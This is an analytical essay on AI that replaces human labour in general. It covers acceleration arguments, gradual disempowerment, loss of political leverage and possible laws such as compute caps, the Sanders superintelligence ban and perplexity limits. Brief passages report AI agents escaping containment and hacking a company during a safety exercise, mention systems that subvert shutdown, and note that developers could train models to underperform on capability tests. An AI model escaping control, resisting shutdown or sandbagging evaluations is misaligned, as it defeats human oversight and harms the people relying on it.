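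This is a large part of Mechanize's case for speed. Barnett and colleagues want to hasten full automation because they expect it to bring material abundance, cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue against relying on AI in medical research alone to get the cures without replacing everyone, because they think the main obstacle is the size of the economy. Nobody could have mass-produced MRI scanners in 1925, however much they spent on medical research, because the scanners need liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and affordable computers, which came from other industries. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it helped few patients until the 1940s, when wartime investment made large-scale fermentation possible. New treatments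 may likewise need industries that don't yet exist, and Barnett and colleagues think AI workers throughout the economy would build those industries soonest.

These examples are good evidence against relying on medical AI alone, but weaker evidence that machines have to do all the work, since human workers built the industries behind both inventions. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, if some tasks always remain for people, wages can grow as fast as the economy does after full automation. The simulations are too stylised to prove that nothing would be lost, but they show that very fast growth is possible without automating every task.

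Barnett and colleagues would reply that any task still left to humans holds back everything else. A thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, but vacuum cleaners would need a person in each room. If the same is true of the industries behind new medicines, stopping short of full automation would lead to deaths that those medicines could have prevented. How many depends on how much of the medical benefit comes from the last stage of automation, which nobody has measured.

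Bostrom calculates what people would lose by delaying superintelligence, given the risk that it kills everyone. His figures don't cover the loss of work. In the simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

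That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that AI becomes safer over time, he finds that some delay is often best, usually months or a few years, and longer if the initial risk is very high. He accepts that waiting for decades might make sense if ordinary medicine were about to cut death rates sharply.

These results count only the interests of people alive today, so they leave out future generations, who would also live with any permanent loss of political power. They also overstate the harm of a short delay. In Bostrom's model, one person in forty dies each year, to match an average of 40 remaining years. This is about three times the actual death rate. At the model's rate, a tenth of the population would die before they could benefit if there were a delay of about four years, as in the example above. At the actual rate, that many deaths would take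 more than a decade.

Much of the disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman also comes down to whether people live to see the benefits. Their model has a single household that never dies, so a delay only postpones its benefits. In Bostrom's model, some people die before the benefits arrive, so the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, and no single date is best for everyone. Haggstrom judges the risks differently from Bostrom. In *Full speed ahead*, he finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and, at 58, worries about being killed by AI before reaching 65.

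### When refusal is hard to undo

Refusing can also do lasting harm. Sunstein says that in environmental policy, every option may cause irreversible losses. A country that burns less fossil fuel may rely more on nuclear power, which has its own lasting risks, and it can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. A pause meant to be brief could become a permanent ban. Work could move into secret or military programmes with less oversight. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. A government might also build a powerful system of surveillance and control to enforce the pause. This last danger is especially relevant here because such a system could take away people's power to change course, which the pause was meant to protect.

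Bostrom does not estimate how likely these possibilities are, but they affect what kind of refusal option value can support. It supports a delay that leaves society free to build universal AI later, but not a permanent ban, which gives up that option. A ban needs the separate argument that universal AI would be bad enough to reject for good. A law that expires unless the legislature renews it would keep the choice open, although it would also give AI companies a regular opportunity to lobby against it.

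Instead of banning a technology or setting a fixed date for its launch, we could let the timing depend on evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, safety tests gradually reveal how dangerous a system is, and the best plan is to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they don't. Bostrom warns that this helps only if the people in charge act on the results. A similar rule for labour might depend on whether displaced people were finding decent work or receiving a secure share of the income from AI.

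### Before building or before use

The three kinds of irreversibility begin at different times. Knowledge becomes hard to contain once someone builds the system, and especially once copies spread. Dependence grows over years of use. People lose the power to change course mostly as machines take over their work, though whoever controlled such a system would have an advantage from the start.

If developers could keep the system in a few secure laboratories, society could study it and still decide later whether to let it replace workers. This would preserve most of the option value, and researchers would learn from the real system instead of guessing. Bostrom recommends something similar for superintelligence, which is to develop it quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

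An AI system that could replace human labour in general might not stay in the laboratory. Thieves might copy its weights, or the developer might start selling its services before a competitor did. If either would probably happen within months, society would have little time to decide what to do once the system existed, so it would be safer to decide before anyone trained it.

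## How the loss of labour would weaken people's political power

If AI that can replace human labour in general turned out badly, people would need the power to change course, but that power may depend on their work. Several writers think rulers listen to ordinary people largely because they need them.

### From work to political leverage

States and firms need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. People can therefore bargain by refusing to work, pay taxes or fight until they get something in return. AI that did all paid work would remove that need, so refusing would no longer hurt anyone in power. Rulers would then have less reason to listen to people or provide for them.

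There is good evidence that governments and employers need people's labour, and that people can use this need to win concessions. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* puts taxes on employment at just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. Strikers have also won limits on automation while their employers still needed them. In 2024, striking American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries. They didn't get it, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from treating AI-generated text as source material.

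AI that could do every paid job would, almost by definition, remove rulers' need for people's work, including that of police officers, soldiers and tax inspectors. What rulers would do next is conjecture, because no government has ever been able to run a country without its people.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over society and have no realistic way to regain it, so more automation is not enough to show permanent disempowerment. But people might have no way to regain their influence if the economy no longer needed their labour. If a government abolished unemployment benefits today, unions could strike, and the government would lose money from the fall in output and taxes until it gave in or lost office. In a fully automated economy, a strike would not reduce output or taxes, so the government would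 lose no money.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this argument from governments to the whole of society. They say that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. People also influence them unintentionally, because the systems need human work and thought to run. Kulveit and colleagues consider this unintentional influence more important, and easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence".

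The economy serves people without anyone having to decide that it should. People can buy coffee, for example, because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and because customers have earned money too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI did the work, most households would stop receiving wages, and production could shift towards whatever the owners of AI, or AI systems managing money, were buying. Firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to faster rivals.

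States would need people less for taxes and for keeping order. Even a dictator needs human police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may stand aside during a coup. Machines might do neither, and could detect a protest before it grew. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need AI to understand their rights.

Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Until now, ideas have depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit weakens if AI systems write, recommend and even consume much of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies would adopt the character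 after a few lines of prompting.

These systems can sometimes keep each other in check, as when a state regulates firms, but their influence on each other can also work against people. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to sway governments and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could do the same. Looser rules would then let it replace more workers and earn more to spend on lobbying.

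Fixing one system can also put more strain on another. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers. This gives the government economic power over people who no longer have any over it. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what voters hear. Giving voters more direct control of the state would leave it more exposed to whatever AI-made culture persuaded them to want.

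People could lose political power even if no AI sought it and every system did exactly what its owner asked. A manager hands decisions to AI because competitors have done so, a defence minister does the same because other countries have, and a lonely person talks to an AI companion because it is always patient. Each choice may be sensible, and nobody has to intend the overall result. Making AI systems obedient would therefore not prevent this loss of power, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

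They say people might either stay rich but lose their influence, or struggle to afford land, energy and food in a wealthy economy that no longer produced much for them. The first outcome could look like success for a long time, with high growth, little crime and efficient public services.

Lobbying, propaganda and competitive pressure all have many precedents. The idea that they would combine to cause an irreversible decline is conjecture, because Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how strongly each system affects the others. They accept that these influences can work in either direction, so an angry public could still elect a government that restrained the companies.

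### Who would hold the power

Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of the power may pass to AI systems themselves. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries more about the people who control those systems. He describes this as an extreme risk, not the future he thinks most likely.

Governments that fear falling behind their rivals could exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help to finance them, and guard their models as military secrets. With this backing, the companies could buy up power stations, chip makers and logistics firms. Businesses that had dismissed their staff would find it hard to leave their AI supplier if it raised its prices. The power to stop work would have passed from workers to the AI companies that replaced them, which could cut off a business or a country they disliked. Carvalho compares such a cutoff to a national strike.

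This concentration would be weaker if powerful AI became cheap enough for anyone to run. Carvalho thought that had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. But cheap AI would not restore the dependence between classes. A feudal lord was far richer than the peasants but needed them to grow food, as well as a blacksmith, a butcher and a steward. With good enough robots, a rich family might need nobody. If it owns a car factory today, it pays taxes on profits, wages and what it buys. If the factory instead made robots to grow the family's food and clean its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax. (A government could still tax the factory or the land, so this is a problem for present taxes more than for taxation in general.)

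Carvalho also expects AI to make protest harder. He cites Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the technology quells unrest. This is some of the most direct evidence in the debate, though it comes from a state that was already authoritarian and still employs human police.

Carvalho concludes that elites would have no reason to support a universal basic income. Saint-Paul (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* that they would, because they need customers. In his model, AI has replaced skilled workers, so everyone earns the same unskilled wage. People buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out.

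Suppose a worker's wage buys ten goods at a price of 1 each, and each good costs 0.5 to make. The firm that makes the fifth good, a necessity, earns 0.5 per worker, and the firm that could make the thirteenth, a luxury, earns nothing. If the government takes half of all profits and pays them out as a basic income, each worker can afford just over 13 goods. Both firms then earn 0.25 per worker after tax, so the luxury producer favours the tax and the producer of the necessity opposes it. Owners as a group earn less, about 3.3 per worker instead of 5. In one version of the model, where owners compete by lobbying, the producers of necessities can keep redistribution at zero.

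So some owners might support a basic income, or even limits on AI, out of self-interest. But the model assumes that unskilled work still pays. If unskilled wages fell to zero, the basic income would too, because it is funded by a tax on the profits from what workers buy.

Carvalho's remedies include using competition policy to limit how much of the economy one company can control, and choosing some legislators by lot. Selection by lot would keep ordinary people in office whatever their economic value, provided the army and officials still obeyed the legislature.

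### Why elites accepted democracy

All these accounts assume that democracy owes a good deal to rulers' need for people. *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) starts from the fact that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, until the past two centuries. The trend towards democracy is recent enough that it may not last. Democracy in ancient Greece faded after a few centuries, though other changes, such as the rise of Christianity and Islam, have lasted much longer.

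Garfinkel uses a theory by Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson to judge whether this trend will last. Landowners feared democracy because voters could divide up a large estate without ruining it. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also needed educated workers, so they gained from the public schools that voters wanted. Resisting reform became riskier as workers gathered in cities and armies came to rely on ordinary recruits.

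Full automation would reverse these changes. People without wages would have more reason to demand the owners' wealth, and schooling them would no longer raise profits. They could not strike, and machines might put down their protests. The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* warned in 2016 that deep inequality would turn elites against democracy, because they would have too much to lose. Garfinkel gives about a four-in-five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than today.

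The historical evidence for this theory is mixed. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted. The need for soldiers is one of the explanations with the clearest support, since European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments wanted willing recruits and higher taxes. In a much older example, *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reports that scarce bronze weapons gave power to a small warrior elite, and that cheaper iron weapons later made mass armies possible and economic inequality fell.

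Fear of revolt is a more disputed cause of democracy. The British prime minister Earl Grey is said to have wanted electoral reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But von Knebel finds little connection across countries between heavily armed citizens and democracy, and doubts that fear of overthrow was the main cause. Gun ownership is a poor measure of how much rulers fear strikes and riots, though, so this finding does not settle whether that fear led to democracy. The explanation based on the need for educated workers has a different weakness, which is that no single factory owner had much reason to pay for schools that took decades to pay off and benefited all employers.

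Being needed was never enough to give people political power. Rulers depended on peasants and slaves for thousands of years without giving them a vote. People gained power when they could also organise and refuse to work. This doesn't refute Garfinkel's argument, which requires only that people can't keep their power once nobody needs them. But that claim is harder to test, because there is no historical case of a population that nobody needed. Von Knebel warns that even ordinary historical comparisons rest on few countries, and that many things changed at once.

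Democracies may also last for reasons different from those that created them. Von Knebel cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20%, which would give rulers a reason to keep democracy. AI could weaken that reason too, if the gain comes from educated and inventive people.

### Oil states and Norway

Governments that live on oil revenue come closest to not needing their citizens' work. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power. A government with oil income needs their taxes less, so it gains less from schools, roads and fair courts. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect, which they call the "intelligence curse". They think the effect would be stronger than oil's, because AI would not run out and could also do the work of soldiers and civil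 servants.

Oil states differ greatly, though. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand.

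Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on their people when they face a credible threat of revolt. This counts against the simple view that a government neglects anyone whose taxes it doesn't need, but it supports the broader claim that people are treated better when they have leverage over their government. Rulers may also provide for people without sharing power with them, as in Oman, where people got hospitals and schools but not democracy. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

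Norway is the best counterexample. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person, and the country has remained a democracy. It already had stable elections, reliable courts and little corruption before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

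That is encouraging for established democracies. But Norway gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, army and oil rigs. Its example shows that a good democracy can survive a large income that owes little to most citizens' work, but not what would happen if the country needed nobody's work. Even Drago and Laine's best case for a world with labour-replacing AI is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where people live well but can hardly change their position.

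### Votes and law without economic leverage

One reply is that people would still have political rights, since no law makes the right to vote depend on having a job. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, says that humans "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI".

According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), people could keep these rights while the real decisions moved to AI. Officials who find human deliberation too slow would hand more of it to AI. They would then lose the skill to question the results, so handing over the next decision would seem sensible. The paper presents this as the main route to disempowerment, but it is a theory about future governments, and nobody has observed the whole process.

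Elections also need enforcement. A president who loses has to leave partly because officials, police and soldiers would stop obeying a president who stayed. If machines did those jobs, enforcement would depend on whom the machines obeyed. A country might be able to make them obey the courts and the constitution, and election results could then still be enforced without the threat of strikes.

Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, thinks both sides oversimplify. In the pessimists' view, which he calls the "thin veneer", democracy and welfare depend on people's hard leverage and would quickly disappear without it. He objects that welfare and charity have grown over centuries, even as smaller, high-technology armies reduced ordinary people's ability to threaten the state. Mechanize relies on the same trend when it predicts that people would live well on redistributed wealth. Leicht accepts that the trend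 is real but sees no strong structural reason why it must continue.

He prefers the "thick veneer" view, in which laws and habits would keep institutions working for some time after full automation, and then slowly decay. People support welfare today partly because they work too, and can imagine losing their job or falling ill. Owners of an automated economy might come to see everyone else as a burden. Because the decline would be slow, people would have little warning, and by the time it was obvious they would lack the leverage to reverse it.

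Leicht cites American cuts to foreign aid as evidence that even inexpensive generosity is fragile. This is weak evidence about welfare at home, because the foreign recipients could not vote in American elections. His account of delay is more convincing than his prediction of eventual decay, which depends on how owners would feel about people whose lives no longer resembled theirs.

### Pensioners

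Pensioners do no paid work, yet they have a great deal of political power. Carvalho himself says that rich countries can't dismantle their welfare states, even though he considers them unaffordable. He asks readers to imagine the political consequences of ending Social Security, the American public pension.

One reply is that pensioners are a special case because they used to work. Leicht notes that welfare systems often treat being without work as a temporary condition before or after a career. Younger workers also have reasons to defend pensions, since they hope to draw one themselves and might have to support their parents without pensions. Pensioners can therefore benefit from workers' leverage, which would disappear if nobody worked.

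Still, their example is evidence that people can vote effectively for decades after they stop working, as long as institutions remain intact. It is stronger evidence against a rapid collapse of political power than against a slow one.

### Broad ownership of capital

If machines produced the income that workers earn now, people could receive it by owning the machines. Autor and Kausik found that a fall in labour's share of income can raise wages, but they warn that democratic governments may become less stable if workers own little capital. They mention Norway's sovereign wealth fund as a way to give most citizens a share of capital.

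A public fund would leave the government in charge of the money, so people would depend on the government much as they would for a basic income. Shares in people's own names would give them an income without a new political decision every year, but they would still need courts to protect their property. Leicht asks why those in power would not simply seize valuable computing capacity from people who had no other leverage.

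People who own assets can also lose influence without anyone taking those assets away. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that the English landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution rich but lost power to entrepreneurs whose wealth grew faster. A family with a fixed share of today's companies could likewise fall behind the owners of new AI companies, even if its income rose.

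Spreading ownership widely would be difficult in itself. Drago and Laine draw on the history book *The Great Leveler*, which concludes that large reductions in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. If that is right, people would have a better chance of getting a lasting share while employers and governments still need them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) similarly argues for taxing AI use early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Workers who can still strike could also demand safeguards that make their shares hard to confiscate, such as constitutional protection and independent courts.

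## How a law could single out AI that replaces labour in general

Governments already have ways of helping people who lose their jobs to machines. Most of these work only if there are other jobs to move into, and the rest last only as long as somebody is willing to pay for them. A law aimed at AI that replaces labour in general would have to do something different, and its drafters would first have to define which systems it covers.

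### Help for people who lose some jobs

Retraining helps only if there is a job to train for. A telephone operator who lost her job could learn to type and find work because offices were hiring typists. If a machine could learn typing, and whatever she studied next, sooner and more cheaply than she could, retraining would not lead to a job.

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. If it covers half the loss, a welder who earned $50,000 and finds work at $40,000 receives $5,000 a year. This would have suited the many operators who moved to lower-paying occupations, but the payments begin only when a worker finds a new job.

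A tax on automation can keep a person employed if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. When a worker costs $40,000 a year and the machine costs $35,000, a 15% tax on the machine is enough. If the machine's cost falls to $1,000, the tax has to be 3,900%, which would in effect ban the machine. A lower tax would raise money without saving the job, and the government would have to decide who gets the money.

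Income support doesn't require the recipient to find work, but somebody has to fund it. If 5% of the workforce is unemployed and the benefit is half the average wage, a levy of about 2.6% on everyone else's pay covers the cost. If 90% were unemployed, the levy would have to be 450%, so the money would have to come from the machines' owners. They would have to keep paying unless capital was owned broadly enough to make the payments unnecessary.

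OpenAI thinks governments will need to go further than this. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that the company's 13-page paper on industrial policy calls for rethinking everything from the tax system to the length of the working day. A shorter day would share out the remaining work, as Keynes imagined with his fifteen-hour week, so it also depends on there being work left to share.

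### Fifty narrow systems

A law could regulate development, by banning certain AI or requiring a licence to build it. It could instead regulate deployment, by restricting how employers use the AI. Or it could allow both and regulate ownership, which determines who receives the income. Only a law on development gives the public a say before anyone builds the AI. Such a law is also the hardest to draft, because officials would have to recognise the AI before it had replaced anybody.

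It is hard for a law to single out AI that replaces labour in general. Suppose nobody builds a general system, but different firms build fifty narrow ones. One reads medical scans, another keeps accounts, another drives lorries. None can do another's work, and none does more than 2% of the country's paid work, but together they do 90% of it. Most people who now work for a living would be about as badly off as if a single general system had replaced them.

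The fifty systems would not quite be universal. When a new occupation appeared, only people could do it until somebody trained a fifty-first system. If that took ten years, people who had lost other work could make a living from the new occupation in the meantime. If it took a week, the firms would together have universal labour-replacing AI, even though each product could do only one kind of work.

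### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines the AI he wants to prevent as AI that combines three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (a broad scope and the ability to adapt) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A self-driving car lacks generality, and a chatbot that only answers questions lacks autonomy. Aguirre argues that people are so effective because they combine all three, and that machines that did the same could replace them wholesale.

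Aguirre would make the developers and hosts of a system with all three properties strictly liable for the harm it does, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Every firm involved would be liable for all of the harm, and executives might face personal or even criminal liability. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control. Aguirre hopes companies would then choose not to build full AGI until they could make it safe. Licences and safety standards would come later because they take longer to set up.

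Liability would do little for workers, however. Courts do not normally award compensation for losing a job to a cheaper competitor, so a system that replaced every accountant in the country without making a mistake might never lead to a claim. Legislators could change this by making lost wages grounds for compensation, but liability would then work much like a tax on automation.

Each of the fifty systems would qualify for Aguirre's safe harbour, because each is narrow. His rules would encourage firms to build them. He approves of combining limited systems into a whole that is general and highly capable, provided people can monitor and control it. That condition might keep people in control, but it would protect few jobs, because one person could supervise many machines.

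A company could also sell a powerful general model as passive and let customers add the software that makes it act on its own. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous.

### Limits on compute

As a backstop, Aguirre proposes caps on compute, measured in FLOP, the elementary calculations a chip performs. The initial caps would be 10²⁷ FLOP in total for the computation behind any AI output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for any running model. Numerical limits are much clearer than terms like "general" or "intelligent". Because only a few companies make the specialised chips, officials could enforce the caps without inspecting every office that has a computer.

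Probably few existing models would exceed the cap on the total. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Aguirre's total may cover more than the training run, so these models could be nearer the cap than their training figures suggest. Narrow systems can use much less computation. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4, so all fifty might fit easily under the cap.

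The cap would also weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition which found that the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for the most capable systems, after five years 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what takes almost 10²⁹ today. Legislators would have to cut the cap about a hundredfold to keep its effect the same.

The speed limit is loose for a different reason. On the estimates Restrepo cites for the human brain, a model at the limit would have the computing power of a hundred to ten thousand brains. A machine that needed about as much computation as the brain of the employee it replaced would be well within the law, and a firm could run as many copies as it had chips for. Aguirre chose the caps to stop runaway superintelligence. He accepts that a cap is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the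 cap is quite low.

A law can also target data centres, which are easy to see. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Fifty narrow systems need data centres just as one general system does, so the halt would slow both. It would also slow harmless uses of AI, and firms could still put better chips in their existing buildings or build abroad.

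### The share of paid work

A law could most directly define this kind of AI by the ability people are worried about, for example by covering any AI that can do half of all paid work.

Two existing measurements fall on opposite sides of the threshold of half. Anthropic's estimate for language models and robots together is about 80% of American working time, while the best agent scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The estimate counts single tasks, and the index counts only whole projects that a client would accept. A legislature could defend using either measure, and AI companies would have strong reason to fight over the choice.

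Both measurements also start from work that exists now, so an agency looking for a universal system would have to keep adding new occupations to its test.

The share of work done by AI is easier to measure within a single field. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI. An AI company has the records to estimate this for its own staff, but nobody has comparable records for every plumber, teacher and solicitor.

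A developer could evade a limit on the share of work an AI system can do by training a model to do badly on the test and restoring its abilities afterwards, or by splitting one product into several. The fifty systems would stay within the limit without any trickery, because none would exceed 2%.

The law could add the shares together and cap the total, as governments do with emissions from many chimneys. But nobody can reliably measure how much work one system has taken from people, as they can with the smoke from one chimney, particularly if firms stop advertising vacancies. It would also be unclear who had broken the law, because the firm whose system took the total over the limit would have done the same thing as the other forty-nine.

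### The Statement on Superintelligence and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The best-known calls for a prohibition name superintelligence instead. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the campaign group the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted this demand in a draft of the data centre bill and named the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the statement's supporters.

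The Statement lists economic obsolescence among the dangers, but it describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Current agents still fail more than half of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, so they do not meet that description, and the ban would not cover any AI now on sale. It also would not cover a system that was only as good as an ordinary employee, even though such a system could replace most employees. The fifty narrow systems would not be covered either.

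The conditions for lifting the ban don't mention work either. Scientists could agree that a superintelligence was safe and controllable even if it was about to put everyone out of work. People who objected to losing their jobs would have to rely on the condition about public buy-in, and the Statement does not explain how to establish that the public had agreed.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a coalition convened by the same institute published in March 2026, keeps the ban and both conditions. It also opposes AI designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist being shut down, and calls for off-switches on powerful systems. It is more explicit about work, calling for major changes to people's working lives to have democratic support. But that demand concerns how society should decide, and a developer could not use it to determine which systems need permission.

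### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the United States. The bill has not passed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

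The bill's definition sets a lower threshold than the Statement does. An AI that only matched people at most desk work would be superintelligent under the bill, so the bill comes closer than the Statement to describing AI that replaces labour in general. But the definition covers only cognitive performance, so a robot's skill at plumbing or nursing would not count.

The bill covers both development and deployment. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, so, unlike the Statement, the bill states no conditions for lifting it. Anyone who tried to evade the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what Sanders and Casar call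 the "corporate death penalty".

The libertarian magazine Reason reported in November 2026 that the bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits. In their summary, Sanders and Casar list subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities that the agency would ensure are removed. Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands. Both capabilities concern whether people can control a system, so an obedient machine that did the work of every clerk in the country and switched off when told to would have neither.

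Each of the fifty narrow systems matches people in one domain, so none would meet the definition alone. If one firm combined them all with a program that sent each job to the right system, a court might treat the whole as a single AI with a broad range. The firm could avoid that by selling the systems separately and leaving customers to connect them.

### Whether the ban reaches today's AI

Reason's report is titled *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, and the wording of the bill's summary partly supports that criticism. The best models already match professionals in most of the comparisons in OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers 44 occupations, a range many people would call broad. Existing AI has also shown some of the dangerous capabilities. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped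 containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A developer's lawyer could reply that the best agent still fails most projects in the Remote Labor Index. A jury might agree with either side, which is a serious defect when the penalty is 20 years in prison. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

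Supporters of the bill can answer that it should cover systems close to the threshold. Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let AI companies make the technology more advanced when they admit they do not fully understand it. Aguirre also favours acting early, because a company that has spent a fortune on a system will be under great pressure to use it.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the ban would stop AI that has done no harm, but not to the complaint that the ban is vague. Congress could make it less vague by exempting existing models by name, or by forbidding systems above some measurable level. Reason also reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

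### Perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose a different kind of measurable level. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. So far it is a proposal for an agreement between companies, though a law could use the same measure.

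The measure is perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had put forward a week earlier as OpenAI's chief scientist. It shows how well a model predicts text. The model works through a passage it has not seen before, and at each step assigns a probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*

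A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely words. Researchers measure perplexity, where lower is better, after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They also call the result the pretraining loss.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Which existing models a legal limit on log-perplexity would cover depends on where the limit is set.

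Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Faisal reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, which show how much this omission matters. The models' capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many tests.

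| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure, and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

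Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies, which divide text into pieces differently and test on different data. He still considers perplexity useful, mainly for tracking one company's progress over time. Even there it can mislead, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart.

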